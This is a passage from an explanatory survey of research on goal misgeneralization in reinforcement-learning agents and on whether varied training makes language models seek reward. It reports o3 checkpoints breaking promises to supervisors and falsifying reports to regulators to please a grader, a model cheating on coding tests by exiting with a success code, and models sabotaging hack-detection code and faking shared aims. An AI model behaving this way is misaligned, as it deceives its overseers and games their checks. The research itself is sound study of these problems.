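The same agent failed differently when Shah and colleagues turned its view upside down. It got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing useful, which is a loss of skill rather than a wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues describe a similar failure in CoinRun, where changing the image contrast made the agent incompetent. An agent that gets stuck usually ends with a score near zero. When the agent followed the bad partner, it kept collecting penalties because it could still find its way around.

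The distinction also affects which remedy to choose. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a world model. Improving the world model should help if the agent has lost a skill, but if its goal is wrong, a better model can help it pursue that goal more effectively.

Langosco and colleagues' formal definition compares how probable the agent's path would be if it were heading for some goal and if it were following a fixed rule for reacting to whatever was in front of it. They tried this on artificial paths in a 20-by-20 grid. A path to where the goal used to be was roughly 8 million times as probable under the goal explanation as under the fixed-rule explanation. For a path that wandered at random from an unfamiliar starting point, the ratio was only about one twentieth.

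This calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. The definition also requires the agent's reward to be low, but as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out, it doesn't specify what counts as low. Shah and colleagues also require the agent to still be capable of the intended task in the new situation, meaning that a little extra training would let it do the task well.

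### Running the test

These experiments suggest a procedure that works for other agents too:

1. List the rival goals. Look for anything that was always present when the agent earned a reward, such as a position, a colour, a partner or an intermediate step. If a grader supplies the reward, one rival is to satisfy the grader, which the next section discusses.
2. Build situations in which the rivals call for different actions, changing one thing at a time.
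3. Check that the agent is still competent. In CoinRun, it should still get past monsters and lava when the coin has moved.
4. Count how often the agent serves each goal, and compare the count with that of a policy that ignores the intended goal.

The comparison in the last step can change whether a result looks like a partial success. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the usual way in *CoinRun*, and it got the moved coin in 59.1% of 50,000 levels. A simple program that chose only among three rightward moves got the coin 55.5% of the time, because coins often lay on its route. The trained agent's small lead may come from its skill at staying alive. Recordings were more informative. In one, the agent kept jumping against the end wall while the coin was visible behind the agent. Counting only levels where the coin is off the usual route would help.

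The test can rule out only the alternative goals it was designed to check. An agent that finds the coin wherever it is placed might still be following the coin's colour, in which case it would also go for any other object of that colour.

### Which cue an agent follows

It would be useful to predict which rival goal an agent will learn. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 agents to find objects in small mazes. Each object, such as a red cross, had a colour and a shape. Some agents trained on one object and others on two in sequence, with 3 million steps per object. The researchers then tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes per pair, and recorded which object the agent reached first.

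Training had not taught the agents how to choose between the objects in these pairs, but their choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score based on three quarters of an agent's results. In about 90% of the remaining pairs, the agent reached the object with the higher score more often.

Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect and black had the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. When the two training objects shared a feature, the agent learned less about the new feature. An agent that trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross mainly became more attracted to red, and it valued crosses much less than an agent that had trained only on the red cross.

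Brown and Young built a simple model of these effects, in which each pair of features has a similarity. If all values start at zero, training on one object gives another object the value

value of new object = value of trained object × (similarity of new to trained) / (similarity of trained to itself)

The similarity of two objects is a sum over pairs of features, one from each object. Cross paired with cross contributes 8.88, red with red 4.52, and red with cross −0.41. A red cross therefore has a similarity to itself of 8.88 + 4.52 − 2 × 0.41, or about 12.6. Its similarity to a blue cross is 7.9 and to a red diamond 3.7. After training on the red cross, the model's value for the blue cross is 63% of its value for the red cross, and its value for the red diamond is 29%.

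When Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents trained on one object, it predicted the choices of agents trained on two objects better than the alternatives they tried. A version that ignored the order of training did almost as well overall, so order matters less than the individual examples suggest. Brown and Young used one type of network and trained each agent only once. The preference for shape is not universal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Neither choice is clearly a mistake if the designers never decided whether the goal was defined by colour or shape.

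An agent's goal can also change during training. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese on an open grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and anywhere on the grid in the rest. At first the mouse moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. Later it headed for the top-left region and passed through the cheese if it could. Finally, it learned to go straight to the cheese.

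Elliott and colleagues explain these stages as a trade-off between simplicity and regret, which is how far the agent's return falls short of the best possible. For an idealised learner, they show that a simple policy beats a better but more complex one for roughly as long as

n × (extra regret) < (difference in complexity) × ln n

where n is the number of episodes so far. With an extra regret of 0.01 and a difference in complexity of 10, the simple policy wins for about 9,100 episodes. If distinguishing levels are ten times rarer, the extra regret falls to 0.001 and the simple policy wins for about 117,000. Nobody has proved that ordinary training follows this formula, but the mouse experiment did show the predicted pattern of falling regret and rising complexity.

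### Training on the levels that expose a wrong goal

The formula suggests showing the agent distinguishing levels more often. The method that Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied does this without anyone having to list the rival goals first. For a policy π and a level θ,

regret(π, θ) = best possible return in θ − return of π in θ

Ordinary training maximises the average return. If 1% of levels are distinguishing and returns lie between 0 and 1, an agent that always pursues the rival goal loses at most 0.01 on average, and training may never correct such a small loss. The minimax regret objective is instead to minimise the policy's highest expected regret over all levels. During training, a program called the adversary picks levels where the agent's regret is high. If a mouse heads for the corner and ignores the cheese, the adversary keeps choosing mazes with the cheese elsewhere. An adversary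 that picked levels with low returns could choose unsolvable mazes, where the regret is zero and the agent has nothing to learn.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy's highest regret over a set of levels is within ε of the minimum, its return is within ε of the best possible for any mix of those levels. In the simple case where the policy can observe the whole level, some policy is optimal in every level, so the minimum is zero. The trained policy's regret is therefore at most ε in each level, and so is its average regret over any mix. Ordinary training has no such guarantee, because if distinguishing levels make up no more than ε of the training levels, a policy that always pursues the rival goal can be within ε of the best average return.

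The guarantee holds only if the adversary can generate distinguishing levels and find the worst ones, and the reward is still correct in those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested how well this works in three grid worlds.

| Grid world | Intended goal | Rival goal | Distinguishing levels needed in ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | About 10% |
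| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

In CoinRun, 2% distinguishing levels was enough, so a designer can't rely on one percentage for every task. Adversaries usually needed far fewer distinguishing levels. The best one, ACCEL, stores levels with high regret and makes small edits to them. When ACCEL was given the exact regret, agents learned the intended goal in all three worlds even with one distinguishing level in 100,000.

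But calculating the exact regret requires knowing the best possible return in every level, which is rarely feasible outside such simple worlds. A practical estimate uses the best return achieved so far in each level. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training on keys and chests. If a level has three chests and the agent has never opened more than one, the estimated regret for opening one is zero, so the adversary doesn't select a level the agent should practise. The adversaries also failed when levels that distinguish the goals were too rare to find. When the training distribution contained none, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create them.

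Sometimes the new levels have no reward signal. Armstrong and colleagues' method, ACE, uses images from these levels to construct two possible rewards that both fit the old levels. A person looks at an example of each and picks the right one, and the agent trains on that reward. In CoinRun, the only environment the researchers tested, this raised the share of moved coins collected from 59.1% to 71.7%. The algorithm is proprietary, and some of the researchers work for the company that owns it.

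### Looking for goals and plans inside the network

Researchers can examine a network's activations to study how it represents its goal, which behaviour tests don't show. In 2023, Mini and colleagues studied a network trained to move a mouse through mazes to cheese, which was always in a 5-by-5 region at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes to the top-right corner, depending on the maze. They found 11 channels, or grids of activations in the network, that tracked the position of the cheese. By raising an activation at the point corresponding to another square, they could often make the mouse go there. When they removed the signal that the cheese produced, the mouse often behaved as if there were no cheese.

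The edits only partly controlled the mouse, which still tended to go to the corner. This network therefore seems to have had several goals that applied in different situations, not one that a researcher could find and replace. It also helps to check whether a finding is about an agent's critic or its policy. In CoinRun, the critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference. Someone who looked only at the critic would have concluded that the agent's goal was to reach the wall, but the policy moved the agent straight through it.

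Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) looked for plans in a model-free network trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one bad push can make a level unsolvable. The network runs several internal steps before each move. They trained linear probes, which are weighted sums of the network's activations, to predict its later moves. Changing the activations along the probes' directions changed what the agent did. The agent also sometimes walked in circles before a difficult move, which gave it more time to compute.

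Bush and colleagues (2025) used probes on a similar agent to read, for each square, the direction from which the agent would enter it and the direction in which it would push a box off it. Together, these predictions formed a plan for the level, which grew both forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. A probe can pick up information that the network doesn't use, but editing the plans changed the agent's moves, which suggests that the agent used them. These studies show that a network can learn to plan without a planning algorithm like MuZero's. A plan could also show researchers where an agent is heading before it gets there, but they would still need distinguishing levels to tell rival goals apart.

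### What a competent agent must know

Richens and colleagues proved in 2025 that an agent that is competent at enough goals must contain a model of its environment. The theorem has these premises:

- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Its rules don't change, the agent sees the full state, and it can eventually get from any state to any other.
- The agent receives its goal as an input. A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences.
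- For every goal of this kind, the agent's probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

It follows that someone who sees only the agent's choices can work out the probability P that an action in a given state leads to a particular next state. The error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / [(n − 1)(1 − δ)] )

The method is to offer the agent bets. Suppose an action opens a door with probability 0.7. The agent can choose as its goal either that the door opens at most k times in ten tries or that it opens more than k times. An ideal agent chooses "more than k" for every k up to 6, and "at most k" from 7 upwards. This switching point shows that the probability is close to 0.7. If the true probability is 0.5 and there are 51 tries, the error in the estimate is at most 0.10 for a perfect agent and 0.11 for one with δ = 0.2. If the agent can handle only single-step goals, its choices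 need not reveal a model of these probabilities.

The theorem reveals little about which goal an agent has learned. Its third premise is that the agent competently pursues whatever goal it receives, which is what a test for goal misgeneralization has to check. The CoinRun agent receives no goal. Two agents could also have the same world model but pursue different goals. "Contain" means only that someone can recover the model from the agent's choices. The theorem doesn't show that the network stores the model in one place or uses it to plan.

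### Learned optimisers

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger and colleagues warned that training, which is a search for network weights that score well, may favour a network that runs a search of its own. This may happen on varied tasks because searching for good actions when needed can take less storage than a rule for every situation. Such a network, which they call a mesa-optimizer, needs an internal objective to rank its options. Training selects networks only by their behaviour, so the network could end up with any objective that produces good behaviour in training.

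Their most worrying case is deceptive alignment. For this to occur, the network must have an objective that extends beyond the current episode, understand that training will change it if it behaves badly, and expect this threat to end eventually. It then has a reason to behave well until the threat ends. Shah and colleagues make a similar point with two hypothetical systems, one that does what its designers intended and one that behaves well only to avoid being shut down. If the two act identically in training, even a perfect reward function will give them the same rewards.

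One objection is that the theory assumes an internal search. Langosco and colleagues and Shah and colleagues both point out that goal misgeneralization can occur without one. The CoinRun agent's network had no recurrent memory, and a simple habit of moving right would explain its behavior. Mini and colleagues' network had several goals, so it doesn't look much like a search guided by one objective either.

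Another objection is that a possible goal is not necessarily a likely one. In 2024, Belrose and Pope criticised arguments that count how many bad goals would fit the training data, because similar counting would falsely predict that neural networks always memorise their training data and fail on new examples. Shah and colleagues also accept that their account shows only that a wrong goal is possible, and that the biases of training usually make one outcome much more likely. But those biases don't always favour the intended goal. In Elliott and colleagues' experiment, going to the corner was the simpler policy.

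The Sokoban agents make the first half of Hubinger and colleagues' argument more plausible, since training alone produced something close to a search. They don't support the second half, because the plans that Bush and colleagues found were for getting boxes onto targets, as the designers intended. Goal tests can detect a wrong goal whether or not the network searches internally, but they would be much less reliable on a deceptively aligned agent, which could behave well whenever it recognised a test.

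## Does varied training make agents seek reward itself?

Training on more varied levels corrected several of the wrong goals described in the previous section. For example, an agent that always runs right no longer reliably scores well once the coin can be anywhere. But an agent that worked out what its grader rewards, and did it, would score well wherever the coin was, so more variety wouldn't correct it.

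*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. The paper gives an example from a late checkpoint, or saved copy, of OpenAI's language model o3. A user asked for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4.

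Reward-seeking and reward hacking can each occur without the other. A coding model may have learned to skip difficult tests out of habit, without reasoning about a grader. A reward-seeker may behave impeccably because it expects good behaviour to earn reward. The definition of reward-seeking covers models that pursue approval as a final aim and those that pursue it as a means to something else, such as avoiding retraining.

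### The argument from variety

The case for expecting more reward-seeking from more varied training has four premises:

1. Training strengthens whatever habits and reasoning tend to precede high reward.
2. Most habits that suit one task are useless in others. Knowing where a game hides its coins doesn't help anyone debug a program.
3. Working out what the grader checks can raise the reward in almost any task that has a grader.
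4. Practice at this in one task carries over to other tasks.

If all four are true, training on each new task strengthens the agent's attention to the grader a little more, while a habit specific to one task is strengthened only by training on that task.

The argument also depends on the model sometimes thinking about its grader before training starts. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes the more general point that the reward can only assess motivations that the model tries out.

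One weakness of the argument is that other things transfer well too. As a commenter on the toy model below pointed out, arithmetic is useful in many tasks and isn't reward-seeking. A more important alternative to reward-seeking is doing what the user asked. If every grader rewards exactly that, a model that follows instructions scores as well as one that studies the grader, and variety gives neither an advantage. The general habits that DeepMind's XLand agents learned from varied training, for example, were useful. The argument is therefore strongest when many of the graders have flaws that a model can find by thinking about the graders.

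### Turner's reply

In a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that people misread what reward does. In a policy-gradient method, the basic update is

change in weights = step size × (return − expected return) × direction that makes the action more likely

The reward appears here only as a multiplier that determines how strongly training reinforces the computations behind an action. Nothing in the formula puts the idea of reward into the network. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) quotes a discussion of Turner's example of a robot rewarded for collecting trash. Training might produce a rule that triggers a grabbing movement whenever a trash detector is active near the centre of the robot's view. The robot would earn plenty of reward with this rule without having any representation of reward.

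An agent will come to seek reward only if, at some point, it acts on a thought about reward and does better as a result. Turner saw no reason to assume that this happens by default. This reply convincingly counters the claim that reinforcement learning must produce reward-seekers. In the extreme case, a network could store the right action for every training situation, however long the training lasted, without ever thinking about reward.

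It is less reassuring about language models. Their pretraining text contains a lot about tests, graders and reinforcement learning, so they can have thoughts about reward before receiving any. Whether training strengthens those thoughts depends on how much they help.

### A toy model of the competition

*Physics of RL*, a post from March 2026, turns this into a small mathematical model. It sorts each attempt at a task by whether the model reasoned about getting reward. If p is the probability of such reasoning, then

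expected reward = p × s_seek + (1 − p) × s_local

where s_seek is the average reward of attempts with this reasoning and s_local the average reward of attempts without it. Four quantities decide which kind of attempt wins:

- The skill gap is s_seek − s_local. While it is positive, training raises p.
- Learnability is how fast each skill improves with practice. Each skill improves only when the model uses it.
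- Transfer is how much a change in one environment carries over to another. Both the skills and the tendency to think about reward can transfer.
- Critical diversity is the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking dominates by the end of training.

A simplified case shows how these interact. Suppose reward-seeking attempts average 0.7 and others 0.3, so the gap is 0.4, and p starts at 1%. If training follows the slope of the expected reward, each unit of training raises the log-odds of reward-seeking, ln[p / (1 − p)], by

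p × (1 − p) × gap = 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.4 ≈ 0.004

This is slow because the model rarely tries reward-seeking. Meanwhile, it gets better at the task by ordinary means. Suppose this local skill catches up after 50 units of training in an environment. Suppose also that the tendency to seek reward transfers completely between environments and local skill doesn't transfer at all.

| Environments | Reward-seeking attempts after training |
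|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% |
| 2 | 1.6% |
| 4 | 4.3% |
| 6 | 89% |
| 8 | 98% |

With up to four environments, p gives little cause for concern. It then grows faster as it rises, because a higher p means more reward-seeking attempts to reinforce. If p starts at 0.1% instead of 1%, the switch takes roughly ten times as many environments, about 51.

*Physics of RL* reports a similar relationship in simulations whose environments differed in their starting values and in how similar they were to each other. Critical diversity plotted against the starting probability was close to a straight line on logarithmic scales. This relationship held only when reward-seeking had an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as local skills. The model can also produce reward-seeking without an initial gap, if skill at pleasing graders improves fast enough to create one.

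### What the toy model leaves out

The post calls several of its assumptions unrealistic. It treats reward-seeking as a single yes-or-no property, simply adds up transfer from different environments, and assumes that skill with reward-seeking develops separately from skill without it. A model can't satisfy a coding grader unless it can code, so the two skills must overlap. The post suggests that letting local skill also improve reward-seeking attempts would make reward-seeking more likely to win out.

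One commenter argued that the overlap could have the opposite effect when skills take resources to learn. If reward-seeking adds little to the local skill it depends on, it isn't worth those resources, and training should develop the local skill further instead. But if reward-seeking replaces many separate skills with one, training should favor it however rare it was at first. Another commenter doubted that thinking about reward is the fastest way to learn, because drives specific to a situation may draw more attention to the strategies that work there.

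One commenter objected that the post's notion of reward-seeking ran together different behaviours and different ways of arriving at them. The fitness assistant, which is rewarded based on heart rate, sleep and steps, could tamper with the reward signal, or it could leave the signal alone and force the user to exercise. It could arrive at either behaviour by planning, or by doing it accidentally and having it reinforced. The reply was that the toy model separates only reasoning about the grading process from taking highly rewarded actions without such reasoning, and doesn't separate good outcomes from bad ones. A reward-seeker might even behave well in a new situation by reasoning about what a good grader would reward there.

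These disputes are hard to settle by argument, and the post proposes experiments. Researchers could build tasks with a known skill gap, first train a language model to think about reward more often, and then run reinforcement learning on each task separately. They could then measure how much each skill transfers and check whether training on more tasks lets a weaker initial tendency overtake a stronger one.

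### Trait Selection Decomposition

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published by the safety organisation Apollo Research in December 2026, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework meant to make such measurements possible in real training. Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research developed it. A trait is a property of a model's behaviour, such as reasoning about the grader, that can become more or less common during training. The framework describes in numbers which training pressures make a trait spread, and the researchers confirmed it empirically in several training pipelines.

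Some arithmetic shows why it helps to separate the pressures. Suppose that 10 of 100 attempts mention the grader and earn 0.8 on average, while the other 90 earn 0.4. If training makes each attempt more likely in proportion to its reward, the share that mention the grader rises from 10% to

(10 × 0.8) / (10 × 0.8 + 90 × 0.4) = 8 / 44 ≈ 18%.

This could happen because thinking about the grader helps, or because the model mentions graders mostly in easy tasks, where every attempt earns 0.8. GRPO, which compares attempts only with other attempts at the same problem, would remove the effect of easy tasks but not that of useful grader reasoning.

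The framework predicts that more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking, even when total compute stays fixed. Adding environments normally adds training too, so suppose the model in the simplified case above has a fixed budget of 300 units. In a single environment, local skill catches up after 50 units and the other 250 add nothing to reward-seeking, which ends at 1.2% of attempts. When the budget is spread over six environments, each gets 50 units, the gap lasts for the whole budget, and reward-seeking ends at 89%. Variety has this effect because it slows the learning of local skills. A seventh environment would change nothing in this example, because the gap already lasts for the whole budget with six.

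### Giving a model opposite beliefs about its grader

Researchers can look for reward-seeking in real models by reading their written reasoning. Højmark and colleagues examined two o3 checkpoints on tasks meant to reveal reward-seeking. The checkpoints reasoned about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. A model can act on what it has learned about graders without writing it down, and its reasoning doesn't always match its final action.

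Stating a grader's preference in the prompt is also a problem because capable models may recognise the statement as a test. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between grader and user as a trap and wrote the code the user would prefer. This looks like loyalty to the user, but it may reflect a guess about what the testers were scoring.

Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model had learned, in four steps:

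1. They wrote a large collection of invented documents, such as news articles and textbook pages. In one collection, the grader rewards a feature f and another authority prefers its opposite.
2. They wrote a matching collection with the preferences swapped.
3. They finetuned one copy of the model on each collection.
4. They gave both copies the same tasks, with no mention of these preferences, and counted how often each showed the feature.

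The measure is the difference between the copies:

grader gap = rate of f when the grader prefers f − rate of f when the grader prefers the opposite

The other authority was the user, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU regulation. The documents describe its position as the opposite of the graders' to rule out a simple misunderstanding. A model that learned only that graders like a certain coding style might adopt that style because it assumed users like it too.

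The method gave sensible results on models whose tendencies the researchers already knew. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a shorter account of the work, describes three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one trained to flatter the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version sided with the authority it had been trained to flatter. Redwood Research had trained another version to cheat on tests, and that version's grader gap was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. A version of the model Kimi K2.5 trained less strongly to cheat shifted much less.

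### Broken promises in o3

The main experiments used checkpoints from a run that trained o3 for capability, without safety training. The average grader gap over 14 evaluations of harmless coding style choices, such as double or single quotation marks, tended to grow during the run, though the size of the trend varied a good deal between evaluations. Preferences between the other authorities changed comparatively little, which is evidence against the explanation that later checkpoints just absorbed all the documents better.

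A second experiment used a higher-stakes choice. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then found that it couldn't complete the task without the tool. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and leaders who want honesty, and the other set swapped these preferences.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
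|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each rate is based on about 300 attempts, so even the early gap is too large to be sampling error. The pattern was similar in a second test, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator.

Before any finetuning, the late checkpoint broke the promise about as often as in the 87% condition, so the documents that rewarded finishing didn't make an honest model dishonest. The opposite documents, however, made the model keep its promise almost every time, even though they said that OpenAI's leaders preferred finishing. An evaluator who saw only this honest behaviour could have thought the model valued honesty.

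These results show that the late checkpoint's behaviour depended strongly on what it had learned about the grader, but they don't show that approval was its final aim. The model may have learned in training that the grader is the most reliable guide to what a task requires, much as a student uses a mark scheme. The results are therefore consistent with Turner's argument that reward need not become the aim. But developers have a problem in either case, because the model followed the grader against the stated wishes of the people responsible for it.

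The experiment also didn't vary the number of training environments. A later checkpoint has had more training, but it is also more capable and probably knows more about its own situation. The results therefore support the claim that more reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, but they don't separate the effect of variety from that of longer training.

### The result did not replicate in Olmo 3

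vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with checkable answers. The effect did not replicate. vigji did this as a project for a training course and published the code, the documents and every output.

Several differences might explain the result. The o3 checkpoints had no safety training, while Olmo's developers trained it on preferred and rejected answers before the reinforcement learning began. Olmo 3 is also fairly small, with at most 32 billion weights, so it may be less able to connect an invented article about graders with a coding task. Its reinforcement learning may also have been too short or too uniform. In the toy model, a run below the critical diversity would produce almost no reward-seeking. OpenAI hasn't published o3's size or a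 list of its training environments, so outsiders can't compare the two runs on these points.

Olmo 3 does become more alert to being tested. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* tracked how often the model mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test. The rate was about 1% in pretraining, rose when the model learned from example answers, fell sharply during preference training and rose again during reinforcement learning. It roughly doubled from the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 to the same-sized Olmo 3.1, which had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning. So a model can notice tests more often without graders' preferences guiding its behaviour, as far as vigji's test could detect.

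A more decisive experiment would train copies of an open model on, say, 5, 50 and 500 environments with the same total compute, then measure the grader gap in each copy. This would test the prediction about variety directly, which neither the o3 study nor the Olmo study did.

### From hacked tests to wider misconduct

Varied training may also matter because, if some of the environments have loopholes, a model can learn something from them that applies well beyond those loopholes.

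MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They used either invented documents or a prompt to teach a pretrained model a few ways to cheat on coding tests. One was to exit the program with a success code before any test could fail. They then trained the model on coding environments from Anthropic's own training in which these tricks worked, and it learned to use them.

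At about the same point in training, the model began to misbehave in ways that earned no reward. It reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning that training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to many other kinds.

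These behaviours probably occur together because pretraining links them. In human-written text, people who knowingly cheat also tend to lie and hide what they did, so reinforcing cheating may also reinforce the other behaviours as part of the same character. This differs from reward-seeking, because an agent that sought only reward would have no reason to sabotage code when doing so earned none.

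The effect is less uniform in open models. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* found it in several training runs, including some with a 7-billion-weight Olmo model. Runs in which a prompt described the tricks produced the most extreme examples, but some runs that used invented documents had a higher overall rate of misconduct. There were only three tricks to find, and the paper suggests that a model may have memorised them. A more varied set might force it to learn a general tendency to look for exploits, which could lead to worse misconduct. This conjecture applies the argument from variety to loopholes instead of tasks.

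The Olmo results are consistent with flawed training environments being the main cause of reward-seeking. Olmo-7b learned to misbehave when researchers gave it tasks with loopholes, while Olmo 3 showed no measurable reward-seeking after its ordinary training. But the two studies measured different things, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Sound environments

If the advantage of reward-seeking comes mostly from flawed graders, developers should start by repairing those graders. The simplified model can illustrate the effect of repairs if local skill is replaced with an agent that does the intended task in every environment and earns 0.8. A reward-seeker earns 0.8 where the grader is sound and 1.0 where it is flawed. If a tenth of the environments are flawed, the average gap is 0.02, and reward-seeking takes about 5,400 units of training to rise from 1% to half of all attempts. If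 a twentieth are flawed, it takes about 10,800. Repairs slow the rise in proportion, but reward-seeking can still reach half of all attempts if training runs long enough.

Making a grader reliable often means changing what it compares. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. When they rewarded it for how concerning its findings were, it learned to manufacture alarming ones. When they rewarded it for identifying a behaviour they had planted, it learned to state conclusions it hadn't established. A judge that compared two investigations of the same model was harder to fool. They also had to include models without hidden bad behaviour in the training to keep false alarms low. With both changes, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the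 much larger Claude Opus 4.6, and hardly ever raised a false alarm.

MacDiarmid and colleagues found that preventing the cheating also prevented the wider misconduct. When developers miss a loophole, one way to limit the damage is GRAFT, which confines what a model learns from hacks.

### Varied safety training

When MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts, it behaved well in chat but still misbehaved as an agent. Training on more varied situations, including agentic ones, was effective.

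This remedy is particularly weak against reward-seekers, which will be honest to collect the reward if they recognise that the grader now rewards honesty. *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) explains the risk in terms of the toy model, in which practice improves a rewarded behaviour and also strengthens the motivation behind it. Safety training could therefore strengthen the habit of checking what the grader rewards, even as scores on every honesty test improved. Højmark and colleagues cite some early evidence from a 2025 study in which training against deception generalised markedly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

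Safety training may achieve more if it comes before reinforcement learning rather than after, when reward-seeking is already common. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, emphasises that reinforcement learning has rich-get-richer dynamics, so a small difference in the starting model can grow into a large one. In the simplified case with six environments, a starting tendency to seek reward of 1% grew to 89%, while one of 0.1% would barely have moved.

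Later training seems to suppress most open reasoning about oversight. According to a discussion under *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, reviewers checking real use at OpenAI confirmed such reasoning in about 0.01% of conversations with the coding agent Codex and 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns. These figures are probably an undercount, according to the same discussion, and it remains unclear how far later training removes the tendency or only hides it.

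### Inoculation prompting

A third remedy is to change the instructions without fixing the loopholes. In inoculation prompting, developers add a sentence to the training prompt saying that exploiting the grader is acceptable in this environment. Training then no longer rewards the model for breaking rules when it cheats, because cheating is permitted. The developers remove the sentence when the model is put to use.

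MacDiarmid and colleagues found that this reduced the wider misconduct by 75–90%, even though the model still cheated in more than 99% of training attempts. The method is easy to apply and works on loopholes that developers haven't found. But it doesn't teach the model to do the task properly, and Højmark and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which the method still led to undesirable behaviour in other situations. It may also do little against reward-seeking itself, because a model with permission to exploit the grader still benefits from working out what the grader checks.

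| Remedy | What it changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sound environments | The extra reward for studying the grader | Misses unknown loopholes |
| Varied safety training | Behaviour in more kinds of situation | A reward-seeker can pass it |
| Inoculation prompting | What the model learns from cheating | The cheating continues in training |

The three remedies are compatible, and combining them seems sensible. Repairing known loopholes helps most against reward-seeking because it reduces the pressure that produces that behavior. Inoculation prompting is a reasonable precaution for the loopholes that remain.

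### Agents that learn from pixels

An Atari agent that starts from random weights has not learned about graders from text. The training procedure receives the reward, but the policy does not, and the score on the screen is a group of pixels like any other. In the toy model, the agent's starting probability of reasoning about a grader is effectively zero, and it stays there however varied the training is, because variety multiplies that probability. Turner's account predicts outcomes like the CoinRun agent's habit of moving right.

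MuZero searches for actions with high predicted reward each time it moves, but it can do this without representing the process that produces reward. Its reward predictor learned from games, so it responds to whatever accompanied reward in them. If the rewarded coin was next to a wall in those games, the search can head for the wall instead of the coin.

An agent that sees its own rewards might behave differently. The agent that followed a bad partner to the wrong spheres could see its past rewards, and using them would have been a simple form of reward-seeking, but it kept following. AdA, by contrast, learned to try things out and repeat whatever brought reward. Varied training favours this general strategy, as the argument predicts, but AdA's designers also intended it.

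The findings on language models apply more directly to agents built from them. SIMA 2 plays from pixels, but the Gemini model inside it was trained on text about tests and rewards, and another Gemini model scored its practice. The language models that now control robots have been trained at length with reinforcement learning on coding and other graded tasks. Nobody has yet measured a grader gap in such an agent, but the method would need few changes. Researchers could finetune one copy of the model on documents saying that the judge of a robot's video rewards speed, for example, and another copy on documents saying that it rewards care, then check whether the robot moves differently.
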